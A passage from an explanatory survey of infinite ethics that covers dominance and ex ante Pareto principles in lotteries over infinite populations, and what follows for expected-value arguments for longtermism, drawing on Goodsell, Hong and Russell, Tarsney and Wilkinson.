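Infinitely many people exist in Two Teams, though only finitely many get cake. Goodsell shows that a similar conflict involving *Anteriority* arises when every possible outcome has a finite population. Under this principle, two lotteries are equally good if each possible person is equally likely to exist under both and, if they exist, has the same chances of each level of welfare.

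In Goodsell's example, God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, which takes *n* tosses, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. Someone on Saturn has already set the blue button to create 2ⁿ Saturnians. An agent must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Everyone created will have the same welfare.

| People created | Probability if the agent sets red | Probability if the agent sets blue |
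|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| … | … | … |

The agent's choice doesn't affect anyone's chance of existing, so by Anteriority the two options are equally good. But in terms of numbers, they differ only in that red gives a 1/2 chance of two new people where blue gives a 1/2 chance of none. If it doesn't matter which people exist, and two more lives of this kind would make things better or worse, then Stochastic Dominance rules out a tie, and Goodsell concludes that we must reject Anteriority. Strangely, the agent then has to find out what happened on Saturn, because the choice would make no difference if the Saturnian had left the buttons alone.

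Restricting Anteriority to cases with finitely many possible people makes it consistent with Goodsell's other premises, but a problem can arise with even two people if there is no limit to how well off they can be. Suppose that under one lottery, Ann and Bob each get 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n. Under another, with the same probability, one of them gets 2 and the other gets 2ⁿ⁺¹, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Under either lottery, each of them has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on. But their combined welfare is 4, 8, 16 and so on under the first, and 6, 10, 18 and so on under the second, with the same probabilities. Anyone who ranks finite worlds by total welfare must therefore prefer the second lottery, even though each person's prospects are the same under both.

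### Giving up Statewise Dominance

Hong and Russell list Arntzenius and Bostrom among those whose theories violate Statewise Dominance, but they describe the violation as a flaw. Ord gives up a related principle more deliberately. His hyperreal method assigns the St Petersburg gamble a small infinite value, so a sure outcome with that value is as good as the gamble. But the gamble always pays a finite amount, so anyone who swaps the sure outcome for it will certainly regret the swap.

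Ord considers assigning the gamble a finite value instead, but for any finite value, some version of the gamble with a limit on tosses has a higher expected value, and the full gamble must be better than that version. Another option is to deny that sure outcomes can have small infinite values, but such values arise naturally when we add up welfare over infinite time or space. Ord's best guess is that the principle fails in infinite contexts, which Ord accepts as a drawback of the theory. The drawback is considerable, because we would sometimes know for certain which option will turn out better and still have no reason to prefer it.

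### Giving up Stochastic Compensation

Some decision theories ignore possibilities that are too strange or too far from actuality, while counting others that are equally improbable. Others divide the possibilities into privileged cases and ignore any case whose probability is too low. Hong has developed ideas of this kind, as have the philosophers Andrew Bacon, Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow.

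Suppose such a theory ignores every state in which the first heads takes more than 20 flips. People in cohort 20 win on flip 20 under One Team Wins, but on flip 21 under Both Teams Can Win. The theory counts only the first of these chances, so One Team Wins is better for these people. The options are still equally good for all other cohorts, so Ex Ante Pareto no longer implies that the two options are equally good overall, and the conflict disappears.

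However, the theory treats the two chances very differently even though both are 1/2²¹. We can change the second option so that everyone gets a hundred cakes if the first 20 flips land tails. That option now gives a person in cohort 20 twice the chance of winning a hundred times as much cake, but the theory still ranks One Team Wins as better for that person. This is hard to accept as a view about what is good for someone.

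### Giving up Interpersonal Compensation

*Finite Anonymity* is the principle that swapping two people's welfare levels leaves a world equally good. It implies Interpersonal Compensation, given that improving one person's life without harming anyone makes a world better. We can always compensate for some people's losses by giving the same goods to others, and then add a little more. Anyone who gives up Interpersonal Compensation must also give up Finite Anonymity.

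One way to do this is *social discounting*, which many economists support. It multiplies each person's welfare by a weight, and the weights have a finite sum. If welfare lies between 0 and 1, every world has a finite weighted total, and ranking lotteries by the expected value of this total satisfies the other three principles. But the weights must shrink towards zero. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a gain of 0.001 for the first person outweighs a gain of 1 for each of the infinitely many people from the twelfth onwards.

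Pure Paretians treat people alike but refuse to make trade-offs between them. They hold that one world is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for everyone. This implies that saving a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer's shoes get muddy. A less extreme version might allow gains to outweigh losses to five people but never losses to six, which seems arbitrary.

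Pure Paretianism also has a problem with risk. Suppose one lottery gives Alice two cakes on heads and Bea two cakes on tails, and a second gives Bea one cake on heads and Alice one on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, pure Paretians can't compare the results. Now consider a third lottery that gives Alice one cake on heads and Bea one on tails. It gives the same probabilities of the same outcomes as the second, and the first always turns out better than it. So if only the probabilities of outcomes matter, the first lottery is better than the second without turning out better in any state.

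Finite Anonymity covers only swaps between finitely many people. If it is extended to all rearrangements, it contradicts Pareto even without risk, as in the puzzle of the endless row of people who each lose one unit. Neither side in the dispute about lotteries can therefore rely on the unrestricted principle.

### Giving up Ex Ante Pareto

Some people reject Ex Ante Pareto because they think the overall pattern of good and bad experiences matters, not who has them. They can also reject Pareto for worlds, and so keep unrestricted anonymity. Wilkinson's position is more moderate, since it keeps Pareto for worlds and rejects it only for risks. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* (forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*) gives an example of what this can involve. Hong and Russell also credit Kowalczyk's undated paper *Risk Times Infinity* with an argument very close to Two Teams.

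An infinite row of people is in danger, and there are two ways to help. One saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The other saves the second person with probability 1/3, the next two with probability 2/9, the next four with probability 4/27, and so on.

| Person | Chance of rescue, first option | Chance of rescue, second option |
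|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3–4 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| 5–8 | 8/27 | 4/27 |
| … | … | … |

The first option gives everyone a better chance, but both options save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities. If it doesn't matter who survives, a ranking based on outcomes must treat them as equally good. If the second option is changed so that it also saves person 1 for certain, it saves one more person in every state, so by Statewise Dominance it is better. But person 1 survives either way, and everyone else still has only half the chance they would have under the first option. Anyone who gives up Ex Ante Pareto needs to explain when reducing people's risks is good and when it makes things worse.

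The blog post *Two New Infinite Paradoxes* defends giving up Ex Ante Pareto for infinite populations. It argues that the principle works in large finite populations because good odds for everyone usually mean that more people gain than lose. In its example, infinitely many people each roll a die, gaining one unit on a 1 to 5 and losing one unit on a 6. Everyone has good prospects, but infinitely many people will gain and infinitely many will lose. There are as many losers as winners, in the sense that we can pair them off, and we could also sort everyone into groups of one winner and a thousand losers.

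Two Teams supports a similar diagnosis. In ordinary cases, people's chances determine the expected number of cakes, but when that number is infinite, we can no longer use those chances to work out which option gives out more cakes. This weakens the intuitive case for Ex Ante Pareto, at least for those who value good chances because of what they lead to.

### Keeping both principles for simpler lotteries

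One could also keep both principles but restrict them to lotteries with finitely many possible worlds. For such lotteries, the ranking that Goodman and Lederman characterise satisfies both a dominance principle and *Ex Ante Indifference*, their principle about lotteries with the same expected value for every person, along with Pareto and Permutation Invariance. The November 2024 version of their paper also has a result that doesn't involve lotteries. It replaces the principles about risk with the assumption that averaging two worlds with a third, person by person and in the same proportions, preserves their order. If each world has only finitely many different levels of welfare, no ranking that satisfies this assumption, Pareto and Permutation Invariance can compare more pairs than Additivity does.

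Some pairs of worlds remain incomparable. Suppose one world gives a cake to each member of an infinite group A, and another gives a cake to each member of a separate infinite group B. Swapping the groups turns each world into the other, so by Permutation Invariance neither is better. They can't be equally good either. If they were, taking a cake from one member of A would make the first world worse than the second. But a different swap of people would still turn each world into the other, so neither could be worse. Goodman and Lederman credit this argument to the philosopher Amanda Askell.

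They also give a simple example of why the restriction to finitely many worlds matters. A lottery gives 1 to person 1 with probability 1/2, to persons 2 and 3 with probability 1/4, to persons 4 to 7 with probability 1/8, and so on, and 0 to everyone else. By Ex Ante Indifference, it is as good as a sure world with values 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each block adds another 1/2, so the sure world's total is infinite, while the lottery always yields a finite total. The sure world is therefore certain to be better than the lottery's result. Restricting the principles avoids the contradiction but leaves an agent who faces such a lottery without guidance.

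Kowalczyk suggests there may be no fact about which principle to restrict. The idea comes from Galileo's puzzle about whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. The squares are only some of the whole numbers, but we can pair each whole number with its square. One response is that our ordinary concept of "fewer" extends to infinite sets in several equally good ways. Similarly, "better" might be indeterminate between a relation that adds up differences in people's expected welfare and one that takes the expected value of the total difference. The two relations agree when only finitely many people could exist.

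Kowalczyk acknowledges the worry that this would turn many disputes in infinite ethics into disputes about words. It would also leave the choice in Egregious Energy without a determinate answer. The proposal requires the two relations to be equally good candidates for what we mean by "better". Hong and Russell complain that a ranking that violates Statewise Dominance changes the subject, which is a reason to doubt that the two are equally good candidates.

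## What the result means for expected-value arguments about the far future

Longtermism is roughly the view that the value of what we can do now depends mainly on how it affects the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a version of it for some decisions, such as which career to choose or how to spend money that could go to any cause. The case rests on the size of the future, since civilisation could last for millions or billions of years and spread across much of the accessible universe.

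The simplest argument for longtermism assumes *risk-neutral totalism*, which ranks finite worlds by total value and lotteries over them by expected total value. If avoiding extinction would lead to a million billion good lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million adds a billion lives in expectation, which is more than almost anything we could do for people alive today. But we can't make this comparison if the expected total is infinite or undefined whatever we do.

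Tarsney and Wilkinson see two threats to expected-value arguments for prioritising the far future. The problems of infinite worlds may force us to give up risk-neutral totalism, or we may be able to extend it to infinite worlds but find that it no longer favours the far future. A version of their 2023 working paper appears as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025).

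### Sum of Value-Probability Differences

Tarsney and Wilkinson start from *Sum of Value-Probability Differences*, a principle that they think follows from every existing proposal for ranking lotteries over infinite worlds, when the proposal is combined with Additivity. For each pair of a location and a possible value, we subtract the probability that the location has that value under the second lottery from the probability under the first, then multiply the result by the value. A location that doesn't exist counts as having value 0. If these products have a positive unconditional sum, the first lottery is better, and if the sum is zero, the two are equally good. If the sum depends on the order of the terms, the principle gives no ranking.

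In their example, each lottery has two equally likely outcomes:

| | Probability | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Persons 1 and 2 each have a 1/2 higher probability of getting 2 under the first lottery, so each contributes 1. Person 3 has a 1/2 lower probability of getting 2, which contributes −1. Everyone else has the same chances either way and contributes nothing. The sum is 1, so the first lottery is better. We get the same answer by comparing expected totals for the first three people, which are 3 under the first lottery and 2 under the second. More generally, if an act changes the prospects of only finitely many locations, we can do an ordinary expected-value calculation for those locations and ignore the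 rest.

Sum of Value-Probability Differences gives no verdict on Egregious Energy, the energy source that improves everyone's prospects but is certain to do infinite net harm. The terms for gains and the terms for losses each have an infinite total, so the sum depends on whether we add location by location or world by world, and the principle doesn't specify an order.

Tarsney and Wilkinson infer that the principle is compatible with either Ex Ante Pareto or Statewise Dominance. This holds in Egregious Energy, but not in general. In Hong and Russell's Two Teams, everyone has the same chance of a cake under both options, so every term in the sum is zero and the principle ranks the options as equally good. Statewise Dominance ranks One Team Wins higher, because it always gives out more cakes. Now suppose that Both Teams Can Win also gives one cake to a spectator, who gets nothing under One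 Team Wins. Only the spectator's prospects differ, so the sum is 1 and the principle favours Both Teams Can Win. Statewise Dominance still favours One Team Wins, which gives out more cakes in every state. Even if the first heads comes on flip 1, it gives out two cakes and the other option gives out one.

So the principle is slightly more controversial than it looks, and anyone who follows Wilkinson in giving up Ex Ante Pareto needs a narrower one. Both sides can accept ordinary expected-value reasoning if the options differ only at a finite set of locations that is the same in every state. There are then only finitely many differences to average, and the order doesn't matter as long as the expected values are finite.

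### Can we affect infinitely many people?

There is good evidence that we can affect things of value in only a finite part of the universe, even if the whole is infinite. The effects of our acts can't travel faster than light, and the universe is heading for heat death, a state in which life as we know it is impossible.

Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss three hypotheses on which we could affect infinitely many locations:

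- Events in our universe may affect other universes. On the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, for example, our descendants might be able to create new universes.
- A future civilisation may be able to perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, and so simulate infinitely many minds.
- Random fluctuations may go on producing brains, and even whole civilisations, forever after heat death. Physicists call the brains Boltzmann brains.

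None of these is established physics. Tarsney and Wilkinson think Boltzmann brains come closest, by a significant margin, to being a plausible implication of established theories. But only some versions of the standard cosmological model imply them, and that implication may be a reason to reject those versions.

Boltzmann brains also cause the least trouble. Our acts may affect which of them come to exist, but we have no evidence that any act makes a particular brain more or less likely, so Sum of Value-Probability Differences lets us ignore them. A supporter of Statewise Dominance needs more than equal chances for each location, as Two Teams shows. But our evidence also seems to give every overall pattern of Boltzmann brains the same probability whatever we do. If so, we can compare the options pattern by pattern, and saving a life today makes the world better for each one.

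The other two hypotheses allow predictable effects. Making humanity more likely to survive this century also makes it more likely that our descendants will one day create new universes or run infinite simulations. What we eat for breakfast may make no difference to those probabilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that the hardest problems may arise in the very choices that longtermism is about.

Evidential decision theory suggests another way our choices might change infinitely many prospects, one that needs no exotic technology. The theory says we should consider what our choices tell us about the world, as well as what they cause. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many people in situations just like ours, and our choices are evidence about what they will do. Even someone who gives this theory only a little credence might have to treat every choice as slightly changing infinitely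 many prospects.

### Easy and hard cases

Some infinite effects are easy to evaluate. Suppose there is a 0.50 chance that an infinite population will exist in which everyone has value 1, and we can raise that chance to 0.51. Each possible person's probability of having value 1 rises by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the sum. Because no terms are negative, the sum is infinite in any order. By Sum of Value-Probability Differences, raising the chance is better, and no finite loss to other people would change that.

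Other cases need a small addition. Suppose the population has a 0.1 chance of existing whatever we do, but we can raise the chance that everyone has a value of 2 from 0.050 to 0.051, while lowering the chance that everyone has a value of 1 from 0.050 to 0.049. This is clearly an improvement, but each person contributes both +0.002 and −0.001, so the sum depends on the order in which we add these terms. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring values from a baseline world in which everyone has a value of 1. The terms for value 1 are then zero, and each person contributes +0.001.

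Now suppose the infinite population would have the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and we can again raise its chance of existing from 0.50 to 0.51.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | … | Unconditional sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 1 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | … | +∞ |
| Values alternate | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | … | None |

The running total of the second row can rise to plus infinity, fall to minus infinity or go back and forth forever, depending on the order in which we add the terms. No choice of baseline fixes this, and it isn't intuitively clear whether this population would be better than none. A third case concerns the values that future societies will hold. If we raise the chance that an infinite population has lives worth 2, 6, 2, 6, … instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, …, we improve the prospects of infinitely many people and worsen those of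 infinitely many others.

A ranking that depends on the order of locations can compare more populations, but not all of them. Ord's hyperreal method relies on an ultrafilter, a rule that classifies some infinite sets of positions as "large". Under this method, the total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … is 1 if the set of odd positions is large and 0 if the set of even positions is. The total of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either a positive or a negative infinite number. No finite description can pick out a particular ultrafilter, and Ord treats any claim that is true on some ultrafilters and false on others as indeterminate. It is therefore indeterminate whether a population with either series of values is better than no population at all.

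Some incomparability is probably unavoidable. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a theorem about rankings of infinite worlds that satisfy Finite Anonymity and count a world as better if every location has more value. Such a ranking must either leave some pairs unranked or be impossible to write down explicitly. They think a ranking that can't be written down explicitly would be arbitrary, since nothing would explain why one world ranks above another.

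Whether incomparability is common depends partly on what the locations are. Suppose we can raise the chance of a future population of humans with good lives and animals with bad ones. If no possible human could have been an animal, the choice helps some locations and harms others. But if locations are positions in space and time, a human might occupy a given position in one world and an animal might occupy it in another, so the effect on every position may be much the same. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, credits Askell with showing that if persons are the locations, "most" pairs of infinite worlds cannot be ranked. This is one reason to prefer positions, as Wilkinson does.

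### What happens to the case for longtermism

Tarsney and Wilkinson's conclusion is conditional. If we can compare our options, the case for longtermism survives and probably becomes stronger. Risk-neutral totalists should give infinite effects absolute priority over finite ones, and almost all the infinite effects we might have are in the far future, since they require either endless time or very advanced technology. (Infinitely good or bad afterlives are a possible exception.)

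This priority holds however small the change in probability, so raising the chance of the infinite happy population by one in a trillion would still outweigh any finite benefit. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that refusing such gambles is worse than accepting them, even when the possible gains are finite but arbitrarily large. For example, someone who refuses must let rankings depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. But unlike the original argument, the strengthened one gives priority to whatever most improves the odds of an infinite future, and those odds depend on the most speculative physics in the model.

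If our options are mostly incomparable, we can't say that improving the prospects of the long-term future makes the world better. Longtermism would then be either false or trivially true, depending on how we define it, and useless as a guide either way. Tarsney and Wilkinson expect that many people would reject risk-neutral totalism rather than accept that no option is better than any other.

Replacing totalism with another theory of population value would not help much. Average utilitarianism, prioritarianism and egalitarianism face similar problems with infinite worlds, and they may also agree with totalism about finite changes. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that various non-additive theories approach additive ones as the unaffected background population grows. They suggest that the agreement should be exact when two infinite populations differ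 only finitely, provided that we can make sense of the proportion of people at each welfare level.

Escaping the problems altogether requires a more radical change, and Tarsney and Wilkinson consider four:

- We could discount value more the later it occurs, so that the future has a finite total. Infinite space would still be a problem, so we might have to discount for distance too.
- We could deny that the impartial value of outcomes matters much to what we should do, and base our choices on partiality towards people close to us or on other moral reasons.
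- We could count only those who will exist whatever we choose.
- We could ignore very small probabilities, including those of baby universes and infinite computers. It is hard to state this policy in a satisfactory way.

All four alternatives would weaken the case for longtermism, but Tarsney and Wilkinson think they have worse drawbacks than extending risk-neutral totalism, though they grant that others will disagree. Both lean towards totalism, and Wilkinson also leans towards risk neutrality. Tarsney doesn't, but expects the correct principles for risk to have similar implications in practice. They hope that the right extension will settle most real choices, but admit that nobody has found it yet.

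### Undefined expectations without infinite worlds

Expected-value arguments about the far future face a separate problem, which is that a prospect may have no expected value even if every possible future has a finite total. Tarsney and Wilkinson set this problem aside, but Wilkinson (2026) addresses it in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. The standard example is the Pasadena game, in which we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the prize is 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and −2ⁿ/*n* when it is even. Multiplying the prizes by their probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose sum depends on the order of the terms, so neither the game nor any lottery with some chance of playing it has an expected value.

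Wilkinson argues that humanity's prospects may have an undefined expected value. In the model, life spreads through space in clusters that become too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. The total value is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan, and may be good or bad. Very large totals are then likely enough that the good outcomes contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity.

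In this model, the total is certain to be finite but has an undefined expected value only if clusters are exactly as likely to reproduce as to die out. If they are more likely to reproduce, there is a positive chance that life never ends, and infinite totals return. If they are less likely to reproduce, the expected total is finite. But uncertainty about the rates makes the result less dependent on their being exactly equal. When the death rate exceeds the birth rate by *d*, one cluster and its descendants last for 1/*d* cluster-years in expectation. If we spread our credence evenly over values of *d* down to zero, the average of 1/*d* is infinite.

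If expected values were undefined, we couldn't compare any two options, even two breakfast cereals that make no difference to the future. Sum of Value-Probability Differences can rank the cereals as equally good, because they leave everyone's prospects unchanged. But we can't use it to decide whether to reduce the risk of extinction, because doing so adds both positive and negative infinite terms to the sum.

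Wilkinson's solution is *Invariant Value Theory*. We order a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, cut off an equal share of probability at each end, and take the expected value of what remains. The lottery's value is the limit of this number as the cuts shrink to zero. If two lotteries have no such limit, we match their outcomes at each percentile and apply the same procedure to the differences. Under this theory, if the future is equally likely to be good or bad, reducing the risk of extinction is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. If the future is more likely to be good, any reduction in the risk, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people today.

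The theory therefore gives the far future the same kind of priority as infinite stakes would. But it violates Independence, one of the axioms from which Wilkinson derived the second Expectations of Differences rule. Another option is to be sensitive to risk, giving extreme outcomes less weight so that the expectations become finite. Wilkinson thinks we don't need risk sensitivity for the cluster model, but grants that more complicated models might produce lotteries that even Invariant Value Theory can't compare.
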